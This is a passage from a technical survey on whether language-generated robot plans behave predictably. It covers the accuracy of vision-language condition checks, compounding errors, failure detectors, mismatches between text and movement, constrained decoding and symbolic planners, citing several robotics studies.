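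A condition can be true as worded and still leave out something the task requires. Garrabé, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics*, call a related fault in plans "subgoal mischaracterization". In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to put a charger into an outlet, which works only if it holds the charger by the plug. If the arm picks it up by another part, "the gripper is holding the charger" would be judged true even from a perfect image. They note that such errors are hard to recover from because the step appears to have succeeded. As a remedy, they have a language model describe the expected outcome of each step in more detail before the robot acts. An operator reading that description might also notice if it didn't mention the plug.

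### How small error rates add up

A robot can check the right conditions and still misjudge them. If it judges each of the five conditions in the drawer plan correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it judges all five correctly 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. At 99% accuracy per condition, that rises to 95%. The table also shows how many of the 500 time steps in a Language-World attempt would contain at least one error.

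| Accuracy of each answer | All five right | Time steps with an error (of 500) | Three answers all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 205 | 73% |
| 95% | 77% | 113 | 86% |
| 99% | 95% | 25 | 97% |

Exactly one condition in the edited drawer plan should be true at any time, so a single wrong answer makes the controller mix skills.

The last column shows a way to reduce these errors. The edited plan depends on only three facts: whether the gripper is closed, above the handle and around it. A vision model could judge these facts, and ordinary software could combine them into the five conditions. Three answers are more likely to all be correct than five. They also can't contradict one another, whereas a model that judges each full condition separately could answer "yes" to both "open and around the handle" and "closed and around the handle", and the controller would mix closing with pulling.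 If software combines the facts, exactly one row always applies, although it may be the wrong one.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because a badly placed camera or poor light can cause several wrong answers at once, and one wrong fact affects every condition that contains it.

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors add up over a whole task. In its simulated benchmark, a conventional planning program chooses the actions, and a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about images, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The model checks each action's preconditions beforehand and its expected effects afterwards. If an answer doesn't match the plan, the model judges the whole scene again and the program makes a new plan.

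Five open models solved an average of 46% of tasks that involved stacking coloured blocks, but only 5% of tasks in a simulated household. The planning program could solve every household task when it received the exact state from the simulator, so the plans did not cause the failures. The stronger models judged relations such as "on" and "left of" almost perfectly in the block tasks, but in the household even the strongest scored below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable".

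A single attempt could require up to 120 answers. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, all 120 would be right only 30% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.9% accuracy per answer. Some errors are harmless, but Merler and colleagues found that one wrong answer could prevent success. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which reports tests of similar conditions on two real robots, also notes that changing one answer can make planning fail.

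A conditional plan can recover more easily from wrong answers because it keeps no record of them. The controller can return to the right row as soon as the next answers are correct. The planning programs in these studies build a sequence of actions on the answers, so an early mistake can make every later action wrong.

### Measured accuracy on robots

Wake and colleagues came closest to testing a conditional plan with a camera. Their humanoid robot had to clear two cups from a café table, one containing coffee and one empty. If a cup contained liquid, the robot had to pour the liquid into a bucket before throwing the cup away. The robot cleared the table in all ten trials but handled both cups correctly in only eight. In the other two, GPT-4o judged that a stained, empty cup still contained liquid. Nothing blocked the camera's view, and a person could have seen from the same image that the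 cup was empty.

Ten trials are too few to give a reliable error rate, and GPT-4o is an old model. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is a much larger test that includes some newer models. It asked 13 models whether robot arms had succeeded in each of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Its measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, averaged 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.75. The scores depended heavily on the recordings, as five of the sources show.

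| Recordings | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Staged grasping and positioning errors | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding with low-cost arms | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| A wide range of tasks with a remotely controlled arm | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Assembly on a board of small parts | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the models do well when the result shows in how an object moved, but perform close to chance when it depends on whether two things made contact. This distinction carries over to the drawer plan, even though the models were judging finished attempts, often from a whole video, rather than conditions during an attempt. "The drawer is open" concerns a large movement that a camera can see, while "The gripper is closed and around the handle" depends on a few millimetres of space between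 the fingers and the handle.

Obvious remedies helped only a little. Cropping the images to the relevant part raised Gemini's average by about two percentage points. A majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, and the vote scored 0.55 on assembly. More reasoning doesn't look promising either. Gemma's explanations were longer on average when its answer was wrong, and Merler and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking models to reason before answering.

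Accuracy can be far higher on a familiar robot. Chen (2026) reports in *RoboJev* a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a model trained on 52,598 records of robot attempts and tested on 268 new attempts, all by the same type of low-cost arm. This figure may not hold elsewhere. Navasardyan and colleagues tested five models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect robot failures, and all five scored below the general-purpose models they were built from. A developer should therefore measure accuracy with the robot, camera and objects that will be used, and measure it again after changing any of them.

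Accuracy is harder to measure for conditions that a language model has just made up. The conditions in *SkillWrapper* came from a model, so no list of correct answers existed and someone had to compare the answers with the images by hand. An operator who reviews a plan with new free-text conditions will often have no accuracy figure for any of them. Limiting plans to conditions already tested on the robot avoids this problem but leaves fewer conditions to choose from. Zentner and colleagues found that limiting conditions to those their function supported could be highly effective, though only in simulation.

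Judging conditions from images also takes time. Chen's model takes 0.26 seconds per attempt on a processor made for data centres. A similar model judging five conditions one after another would take 1.3 seconds, during which an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel 13 centimetres. Software could judge the conditions in parallel, but the answers would still be slightly out of date.

### Brief errors and persistent errors

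These error rates may make conditional plans look worse than they are, because the controller checks every condition repeatedly. If a blurred image leads to a wrong answer, the next check will probably be right, and the arm will hardly have moved in between. A developer can also take a majority vote over several images. With five images and independent errors, this reduces a 5% error rate to about 0.1%, but the robot reacts a little later to real changes.

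This works when the errors are brief and the action is easy to undo. If an error lasts a twentieth of a second, an arm that moved the wrong way can move back, but a gripper that opened while carrying a glass may have dropped it.

Repeated judging doesn't help when each new image contains the same cause of error. The stain in the café cup would have looked the same a second later. Another such cause is occlusion, where something blocks the camera's view. The robot often blocks the view itself, and Gao and colleagues point out that a reaching arm can hide the object it is reaching for. In the drawer plan, the hand is most likely to cover the handle when rows 4 and 5 depend on whether the gripper is around it.

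Moving the camera can help. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) queries a vision-language model about each condition in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. If the answers agree, the system checks whether the view was good enough to support them, and if not, it looks for a better viewpoint. This check is useful because all five answers come from the same image and can agree but still be wrong, although the check relies on the same model that gave the answers.

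More camera views don't guarantee a better answer. In one attempt that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, the robot failed to pick up some grapes. In one view the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's fingers, but the other two showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded.

For some conditions, a different sensor would help more than a better camera view. Gao and colleagues note that an image can leave an object's mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain, and that a gripper can be closed without holding the object securely. A position sensor in the fingers can measure whether the gripper is closed, and a force sensor can help show whether it is holding something. Four of the sources in FailBench include force or sound recordings, but the tested models received only images and the instruction.

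An engineer could use a model checker to help decide which facts need the most reliable sensor. The edited drawer plan satisfies the rule that the robot lowers the gripper only when it is open, as long as every answer is correct. The engineer could make one fact at a time wrong in the model and run the check again. The robot may lower the gripper in the wrong place if "above" or "around" is wrong, but the gripper is still open. If "closed", which comes from the finger sensor, is wrong, the robot can lower a closed gripper onto the handle and break the rule. This rule therefore depends only on the finger sensor, even if the camera is often wrong.

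### A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no"

A wrong "yes" can have much worse results than a wrong "no". In *From Dialogue to Execution*, by Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026), a two-armed robot controlled by a behaviour tree acted out making a smoothie. After each action, a vision-language model compared images from before and after it and judged a condition such as "the strawberry is in the blender". If the answer was "no", the robot tried again, and after three failed attempts it called for help. A wrong "no" therefore led to at most a few more attempts and a call to staff. A wrong "yes" sent the robot on to the next step without the strawberry, and nothing in the tree limited the consequences. Suzuki and colleagues recommend answering "no" whenever the model is uncertain.

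They did not measure how often the model was wrong, but a rough calculation shows why the recommendation matters. The robot got the strawberry into the blender in only 3 of 10 attempts. If the model recognised 77% of successes and 77% of failures, about the level of the best model in FailBench, it would correctly report success in 23% of attempts and wrongly report it in 16%. About four in ten reported successes would then be false, and the share would be higher for a less reliable skill.

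The models that Navasardyan and colleagues examined tended to judge that attempts had succeeded. In the explanations they read, Gemma often mentioned a doubt and then answered "success" anyway. One explanation included the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening, but no answer to it. One source contained only failed attempts, 30 in all, and Gemini 3 Flash classified 12 of them as failures in the main test and 17 in a later run. Not every model had this bias, and two of the specialised ones answered "failure" to almost everything.

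Answering "no" when in doubt works well in a tree where "no" means "try again", but in a conditional plan the safer answer depends on the condition's wording. The table gives two made-up examples for a robot that closes drawers. It assumes that the controller stops when no condition is true.

| Condition | Skill | Result of a wrong "yes" | Result of a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hand is in the drawer | Close the drawer | The drawer closes on a hand | The drawer stays open |
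| A hand is in the drawer | Stop | The robot stops for no reason | The robot may carry on closing the drawer |

When the camera can't see into the drawer, answering "no" is safe under the first wording but dangerous under the second. An operator can therefore make a plan safer by wording a condition so that the robot needs positive evidence before it does anything risky. This would not help with the controller that Zentner and colleagues trained, because it keeps moving when every condition is false.

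Software can also allow "unknown" as a third answer. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the vision-language model may give this answer, but the system then treats it as "false", which brings back the problem in the table. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a system that keeps "known to be true", "known to be false" and "unknown" separate. For example, it is unknown whether a drawer is empty until the robot has looked inside. A conditional plan could include a row such as "if it is unknown whether the gripper is around the handle, move the camera". The operator could then read in the plan what the robot does when a condition is unknown.

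The probability that the model gives to each answer is a finer measure of doubt. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a method that reads the probabilities of "true" and "false" from inside the model and passes them to a planner, which can then allow for several possible states. The method assumes that errors in judging different conditions are independent, apart from known constraints such as two conditions that can't both be true. If conditions are linked in ways these constraints don't cover, the planner can be overcautious.

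If the same probabilities were passed straight to Zentner and colleagues' controller, the robot would keep moving even when it was unclear which condition held. Suppose the model gives one condition in a five-row plan a probability of 0.6, another 0.4 and the rest zero. With a scale of b = 10, the controller's formula gives the first skill a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.12. The robot would carry out a slightly altered version of the first skill when it should probably stop and look again. A developer would need to add a separate rule, such as pausing the arm unless one condition has a probability above 0.95.

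### Objects and hazards that no condition mentions

Suppose a robot judges all five conditions of the drawer plan perfectly, but a glass of water stands on the front edge of the drawer and a child has a hand on the rail. The conditions mention only the gripper, the drawer and its handle, so the glass and the child don't change any of the answers. Once the gripper closes around the handle, row 5 applies and the robot pulls despite both hazards.

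More accurate answers don't help here, because no condition concerns the glass or the child. The operator can't find the problem by checking the five rows one by one either, since each is correct. Someone has to think of what else might be in the kitchen, without any hint from the plan's text.

Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their tree is fixed before the robot starts, so it can handle unexpected situations only through existing branches. Calling for help after three failures is a useful branch because it works whatever caused the failures. But the robot has to detect a failure first, and pulling a drawer open with a glass on it would count as a success.

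One possible remedy is to add a broad condition, such as "something is in the way". This covers more than a list of named objects, but vision-language models may not judge it well. Navasardyan and colleagues found that a model reported success in recordings where a bowl lay upside down throughout, or where a knife lay across the opening an object had to go into. The model seemed to check only whether the arm had made the right movement, not whether the scene allowed the task. The researchers read only a small share of the errors, so it isn't clear how common this is.

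A broad condition such as "a person is within reach" should also be checked outside the plan, by a check that can override the plan, as emergency stops on machines usually do. If the condition were only a row in the plan that called for "stop", it could be true at the same time as the condition in row 5, which calls for pulling. The controller would then give each skill about half the weight, and the robot would not fully stop.

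Other protections don't depend on recognising the hazard. A limit on the arm's force reduces the harm from pulling against a child's hand, even if the child never appears in the camera images. It wouldn't protect the glass of water, because a drawer with a glass on it takes hardly any more force to open. To protect the glass, someone has to look at the drawer before the robot starts, which an operator who has only the text of the plan can't do.

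## Does the robot carry out the skill that the plan names?

Row 5 of the drawer plan calls for "pull the drawer open". Even if the robot judges every condition correctly and this row applies, the arm may do something the operator didn't expect. The pull may be impossible from where the arm is. The action decoder may have learned a movement that doesn't fit the words. Or the movement may fit the words but be too fast or too hard, because the words don't specify speed, force, path or contact.

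### Skills that can't succeed from the present position

Row 5 requires the gripper to be closed around the handle. An arm on a bench close to the cabinet can meet that condition but still have no room to pull back. Gao and colleagues point out that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can, so the same plan could work on one robot and fail on another.

A skill can also succeed in a way that makes a later one fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, gives the example of an arm that uses an L-shaped hook to pull a block within reach. If the arm grips the hook in the wrong place, it still picks up the hook but can't reach the block with it. Similarly, the gripper could close on the end of the drawer handle and slip off during the pull.

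STAP, a method in the thesis, estimates before execution whether a whole sequence of skills will work. Each skill has settings, such as where the gripper takes hold of the hook. A trained network Q estimates the probability that the skill succeeds from a given state with given settings, and another network predicts the state the skill will leave behind. The score for a sequence of H skills is

J = E[Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)]

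where sₕ is the predicted state before skill h, aₕ holds its settings, and E is the average over predicted states. The program tries many settings, most of them close to what each skill would choose by itself, and keeps the set with the highest score. Agia multiplies the estimates because one failed skill ruins the task. Ten skills with a 0.9 chance each add up to 9, and so do nine certain skills and one impossible one, but the products are about 0.35 and 0.

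The nine test tasks involved fetching objects with a hook, packing blocks onto a rack, and clearing obstacles so that the arm could push a block under the rack. Agia trained each skill separately, without training on these sequences. STAP's estimates can be far too high in states unlike those in training, so it also measures the uncertainty of each estimate and can discard the uncertain ones.

STAP requires the order of the skills, which a conditional plan doesn't fix. A developer would first have to predict which rows will apply and in what order, perhaps from the state machine used for model checking. A simpler option is to use the same kind of estimate to judge a plan's conditions, as Zentner and colleagues suggest doing with value functions like SayCan's. Row 5 could then apply only when a pull was likely to work. The estimate would still be wrong about a locked drawer if every drawer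 in training had been unlocked.

### What the demonstrations teach

When the decoder learns from demonstrations, those demonstrations determine which movement "pull the drawer open" produces. Two experiments in Agia's thesis show how much that movement can differ from what a reader would assume. Both experiments used a real robot arm and a network trained on 120 to 160 demonstrations, but no conditional plan.

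In the first task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and set it down. The trained network always slid it. When the weight inside the bin was then redistributed, which was not visible from outside, the network failed in all 25 trials.

Agia used a method called CUPID to find the demonstrations responsible. CUPID estimates how giving each demonstration more weight in training would have changed the robot's actions in the trials. It scores a demonstration higher for influencing successful trials and lower for influencing failed ones. After retraining on demonstrations CUPID selected, the robot picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

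"Tuck the bin under the receptacle" describes the robot's behaviour equally well before and after retraining, although the robot used to slide the bin and now lifts it. An operator who approved that step after watching the bin slide may never have seen the lift. Lifting was an improvement in this test, but a lifted bin can fall on someone's foot. An approval should therefore specify both the plan and the decoder version, and lapse when either changes.

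In the second experiment, the robot had to take a book from a shelf. The right direction to pull depended on whether another book lay on top. The two directions were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after retraining on demonstrations chosen by CUPID. An operator could not have predicted these failures from a plan, because no sensible condition for taking a book would mention the background colour.

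Demonstrations chosen with CUPID also improved π0, a larger vision-language-action model with extensive prior training. Agia takes this as a sign that such training doesn't by itself teach a model to ignore unreliable strategies.

### What the name leaves out

A slow pull and a hard jerk both fit "pull the drawer open". An operator could write "pull the drawer open gently", but in Zentner and colleagues' system this only changes the numerical code that the decoder receives. If no plan in training used the word "gently", the decoder was never trained to connect it with a softer pull. A force limit in the low-level control applies however the operator words the skill.

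Some skill names describe a result more than a movement. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to wash a cup. The arm can make all the right motions and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs a separate check.

The robot can sometimes discover information that the words and images don't provide. Gao and colleagues note that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force. A skill for opening drawers could begin with a light tug and stop if the drawer didn't move.

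### Detecting failure during the movement

Agia's Sentinel system uses two detectors to monitor the robot for failures as it works. The faster one, STAC, is for networks that predict several movements ahead. Successive predictions overlap in time, and on a familiar task the overlapping parts should largely agree. STAC samples many predictions at each step, measures how much their distribution has changed, and adds up the changes over the attempt. It gives a warning when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful attempts stayed below. The slower detector uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on a video of the attempt so far, a description of the task and the time elapsed.

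| Test | Failures detected by STAC alone | Failures detected by both together |
|---|---|---|
| Two simulated robots close a box, erratic failures | 99% | 100% |
| Simulated box and covering tasks, mostly steady movement without progress | 44% | 93% |
| Real robot pushes a chair (10 failures) | 80% | 100% |

Together, the detectors also gave false alarms in 13% of the successful attempts in the first test and in one of the ten successful attempts with the chair.

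The 44% matters most for skill names. A decoder that has learned the wrong movement may carry it out steadily, so STAC has nothing unusual to detect. The video check can still catch the error because it compares the movement with a description in words. But GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, and the robot would have opened a drawer by then. Newer models may be faster.

Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. Its only formal guarantee limits STAC's false alarms on attempts similar to those used to set its threshold, and doesn't cover missed failures. STAC also needs overlapping predictions, so it wouldn't work directly with Zentner and colleagues' decoder, which outputs one action at a time. The video check would work with any controller.

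### Models that write a plan and then act

Some vision-language-action models write a short plan or a reason before they move, so researchers can compare the text with the action. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a model from π0 for simulated household tasks. On familiar tasks, the version with the smallest training set always wrote correct plans, and most failures came from the movements. In one case, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

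The SEAL method checks the movements before the robot makes them. The model generates ten candidate sequences of movements for the current step of its plan, and a simulator predicts the outcome of each. SEAL then uses GPT-4o to check whether each predicted outcome fulfils the step, based on the text of the step, an image from the start of the attempt and an image of the predicted outcome. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

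SEAL succeeded on 94% to 97% of attempts at familiar tasks. It beat earlier methods by up to 15 percentage points on new combinations of known skills. With a changed camera position and background, it reached only 45%, still over 17 points better than the next-best method. SEAL can't help when all ten candidates are bad.

All the tests took place in simulation, and the robot acted in the same simulator that predicted the outcomes, so the predictions were unusually accurate. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. The check also compares only two images, which can't show how hard the arm pressed or much about the path it took.

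In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied whether the stages of a driving model's output agree with each other. Their model describes the scene, gives a reason for a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then outputs a path for the car. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged five links between these stages on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table shows the results for three of the links and the share of outputs that passed all five.

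| Training | Named manoeuvre fits the reason | Path fits the named manoeuvre | Path fits the reason | All five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95% | 60% | 43% | 28% |
| Further training for accurate paths | 96% | 74% | 59% | 43% |
| Further training for accurate paths and agreement | 97% | 83% | 71% | 61% |

The named manoeuvre nearly always fitted the reason, but the path often didn't match the manoeuvre. The two links that the table leaves out were also weak. For the three models in the same order, the reason followed from the scene description in 69%, 73% and 86% of outputs, and the description fitted the scene in only 48%, 52% and 69%. An operator who read only the text could have noticed a reason that didn't follow from the description, but not a wrong description or a mismatched path. Training for agreement improved it considerably and made the paths only slightly less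 accurate. However, the agreement score used in training came from a network trained on Gemini's judgements, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini would rate as consistent. In a check on 100 outputs, Gemini's judgements matched the majority view of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but it produced a path that sped up. The model trained for agreement gave both a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. This difference is too small to show that one is better. All the models did badly, though the edited images were unlike anything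 in their training, and no car drove these paths.

Agreement between the text and the movement doesn't prove that the text caused the movement. As Foutter and colleagues explain, a network could compute a path from the image alone and produce text that happens to fit. A stronger test is to change the text and leave everything else the same. If the text controls the path, replacing "keep to the lane" with "turn right" should make the path turn right.

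A developer could do the same with a conditional plan, for example by changing row 4 from "close the gripper" to "open the gripper". If the fingers still close, the decoder is relying on the state rather than the skill name, so an operator's edit to that row would have no effect either.

A conditional plan is easier to test in this way because its skill names stay the same throughout the task and come from outside the decoder. A developer can test each name many times before anyone approves the plan. A vision-language-action model writes new text as it acts, and the same network chooses the movements. In *ThinkAct* (2025), the plan reaches the action network as a numerical code, so there may be no sentence to change. Even with a fixed plan, though, the decoder may not follow it. Wu and colleagues' robot failed with plans that were already correct.

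### Scripted skills and learned skills

Engineers can inspect a scripted skill by reading its code. The scripted skills in Language-World are stateless linear controllers, which means that each computes its command from the present state with a simple formula and keeps no memory. A typical formula of this kind is

v = g (x_target − x)

where x is the position of the hand, v is its velocity and g is a fixed number. If g is 2 per second and the hand is 30 centimetres from the target, it starts at 60 centimetres a second and slows down as it approaches. An engineer can work out the top speed before the robot moves. The formula also sends the hand in a straight line, so it will hit anything in between. The code doesn't show whether the fingers will hold the handle, and that still takes a test.

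A learned skill has no such formula to read, so its developer has to rely mainly on tests, which need many trials. If a skill works 25 times out of 25, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and a shifted weight inside a bin can be enough of a change that it no longer applies. CUPID allows some inspection by showing which demonstrations influenced a failure, but only after the failure has happened.

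In Zentner and colleagues' experiments, the trained networks completed more of the 50 tasks than the scripted skills did. Agia notes that one skill library can contain both handcrafted and learned skills, so a developer could script the movements that might hurt someone and train the rest. The plan's wording wouldn't show which skills are learned, so the plan should mark them.

### What an operator needs beside the plan

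An operator can't judge "pull the drawer open" from the words alone. A short data sheet for each skill would help. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Example for "pull the drawer open" |
|---|---|
| Version | Decoder 7, trained on 40 demonstrations of this skill |
| Tested range | Handles 70 to 110 cm above the floor, drawers up to 5 kg |
| Results | 291 of 300 pulls opened the drawer, and the gripper slipped in the other 9 |
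| Limits set in low-level control | 40 newtons of force, 15 cm per second |
| Not tested | Locked drawers, objects standing on the drawer |

Software can enforce part of the tested range. For example, it can keep the robot from starting if the camera locates a handle at 120 centimetres. The camera can't measure how heavy the drawer is, so the operator has to check that or rely on the force limit.

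The operator should also be able to watch a simulation that starts from the robot's current position and uses the same version of the decoder. The camera can't measure weight or friction, so the simulator has to assume values for them. Running the simulation with a light drawer, a heavy one and one that sticks would show whether the movement depends on those assumptions.

After retraining, a developer can repeat the same runs and compare the new paths and forces with the old ones. If they differ noticeably, the operator should review the skill again, even though the plan's text hasn't changed.

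## Do restricted plan formats keep behaviour predictable?

A developer who wants a predictable robot can freeze the plan, restrict the words it may contain or restrict its syntax. Whether this works depends on what "predictable" means. People use the word for at least three things:

- Repeatable planning: the same instruction yields the same plan.
- Repeatable behaviour: the same plan yields the same behaviour.
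- Bounded behaviour: everything the robot does stays within a known set.

A robot can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a robot that writes a new plan every morning doesn't plan repeatably, but a limit in its motors can still cap its force.

| Restriction | Repeatable planning | Repeatable behaviour | Bounded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the plan | Yes, as long as the robot reuses the saved text | No | No |
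| Restricting the vocabulary | No | No | Only if each listed skill is bounded and the controller runs one at a time |
| Restricting the syntax | No | No | No |

Language models often give different answers to the same request, and freezing a plan avoids this by saving the approved text. Some of Schroder and colleagues' participants noticed such variation with similar requests. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable next word, but its answers may still vary. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) ran maths problems mainly at temperature zero, and one model's accuracy still differed by up to about six percentage points between batches. Fan attributes this to randomness in the provider's service.

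A closed vocabulary still allows a great many plans. Language-World's 30 scripted skills and, say, 300 conditions give 9,000 possible rows and about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible five-row plans, a known set but too large for anyone to review. The 30 skills also don't limit the arm to 30 movements, because the controller that Zentner and colleagues trained mixes skills when conditions overlap.

None of the three restrictions guarantees repeatable behaviour, which would require the same starting state, sensor readings and action decoder version.

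### How software enforces a format

Schema validation checks the model's output after the model has finished writing it. A schema is a machine-readable set of rules, such as which fields the output must have, which words may fill them and how large a number may be. A program rejects any output that breaks these rules.

Constrained decoding takes place while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the others:

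P′(t) = P(t) / Z for an allowed token t, and 0 for a forbidden one

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks a robot to knock on a door, but its only skills are "push" and "pull". The model might give "knock" a probability of 0.97, "push" 0.02 and "pull" 0.01. Z, the total probability of the listed skills, is then 0.03. After the software removes "knock" and rescales the rest, "push" has a probability of 0.67 and "pull" 0.33. The finished plan uses a listed skill, so the operator can't tell from it that 97% of the probability was on a different word. With schema validation, the software would have rejected "knock", and the operator would have learned that the robot can't knock.

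A developer can keep this information by recording Z and warning the operator when it is very low. Adding "no listed skill fits" to the list also helps, because the model can then decline without breaking the format.

### A valid plan that does the opposite

Suppose the instruction is "close the drawer, but only if nothing is sticking out of it", and the model writes this plan in JSON, a common format for structured data:

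```
[
  {"condition": "an object is sticking out of the drawer",
   "skill": "push the drawer closed"},
  {"condition": "no object is sticking out of the drawer",
   "skill": "stay still"}
]
```

The JSON is valid. Each row has both fields, and we can assume that both conditions and both skills are on the robot's lists. Exactly one condition is always true, so the plan has no coverage gap or overlap. But the two skills are swapped, so the robot closes the drawer only when something is in the way.

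*SLoSa* (2026), which trains small language models to plan for robots, separates four kinds of failure: output that software can't parse, actions whose preconditions don't hold, broken safety rules and missed goals. A format check catches only the unparseable output. The drawer plan parses correctly but breaks the safety rule in one case and misses the goal in the other.

### Validated calls on a real robot

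*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses schema validation on a robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and other materials. Claude Sonnet 4 interprets the instruction and identifies the source and target. If the instruction is clear, the software runs a fixed sequence of picking up, moving, pouring and putting down. If it is unclear, the model can query the camera system or ask the user, but it can't move the arm. The task stops if the instruction remains unclear.

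Every action is a call such as "pour", with an object's name and a few numbers. The software checks that the call has the right fields, that the tilt and duration are within limits, and that the camera system has registered the object. The language model can't specify positions or paths. A motion planner finds a path, and the arm moves only if the path is reachable and free of collisions in a 3D model of the scene.

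Hong and colleagues compared this system with a hand-written script that used the same movements, and with a version that kept the language model and all the checks but let the model choose the order of the calls. They also removed two recovery features in turn: a safe position that the arm returns to between risky stages, and retries after a failed attempt. The table shows successes in ten trials.

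| Task | Full system | Script | Model chooses order | No safe position | No retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, little clutter | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Several sources | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Several materials | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Complex, cluttered scene | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total (of 40) | 29 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 10 |

The script always used the same sequence, so its planning was the most repeatable, but it succeeded only once in the cluttered scene. A predictable plan therefore didn't give a predictable result. Letting the model choose the order led to ten fewer successes, even though each call went through the same checks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to calls that referred to the wrong thing or came in the wrong order.

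The results don't show how much schema validation helped, because every version with a language model kept it. Hong and colleagues don't report how many calls the checks rejected or how often the robot broke a safety rule. If Claude rarely wrote an invalid call, the checks may have made little difference to the 29 successes. The recovery features clearly mattered more than the fixed order, though ten trials per task are too few to compare individual tasks.

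The checks limit the arm's behaviour only in the model of the scene. In a separate test, the arm successfully put fruit into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the failed trial, the system wrongly estimated the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view, and the arm hit something as it moved in to grasp.

### Combining a language model with a symbolic planner

Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) measured repeatability directly in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*. In their system, an engineer defines each action by stating what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. A symbolic planner, a conventional search program, uses these definitions to find sequences of actions.

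They compared three versions. In the simplest, a language model chose one action at a time. In the second, a symbolic planner also checked each action's preconditions and, where it could, added steps to satisfy them. In the full version, the language model also wrote a goal, and the symbolic planner tried to solve the whole task before falling back on the language model.

GPT-4o completed 62% of 134 household tasks in a text simulation without the planner, 97% with the precondition check and 98.5% with the full system. In the version with only the check, 23% of the actions GPT-4o proposed were invalid, and the planner recovered 70% of those. Restricting GPT-4o to a fixed list of actions had not prevented these errors.

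Byrd and colleagues ran ten of the tasks ten times each to test repeatability. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same task.

| Planner | Success | Average steps | Variation in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 60% | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, full system | 100% | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama 8B alone | 7% | 31.1 | 3.1 |
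| Llama 8B, full system | 77% | 23.6 | 11.5 |

The full system made GPT-4o more consistent, but it made the much smaller Llama 8B less consistent and far more successful. Llama alone was consistent because it nearly always failed, so a repeatability score means little without a success rate.

These figures don't show whether the system wrote the same plan each time, because two runs with 11 steps could contain different actions. The symbolic planner made success more repeatable, but it didn't make planning fully repeatable. All 100 of GPT-4o's runs succeeded, but they varied in length.

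Byrd and colleagues also tried ten tasks on a real four-legged robot with an arm. The full system completed all ten, the language model with precondition checks completed seven, the language model alone five, and the symbolic planner alone three. They apparently ran each version about once per task, so the results give little evidence about repeatability.

### Enforcing rules while the model writes

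Besides spelling and layout, constrained decoding can enforce rules about the order of actions in a plan, as it does in *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). A language model first translates the user's command into linear temporal logic, the notation engineers use for model checking. To reduce translation errors, the model writes 20 paraphrases of the command and ten formulas for each. The software then groups formulas that mean the same thing and chooses one from the largest group.

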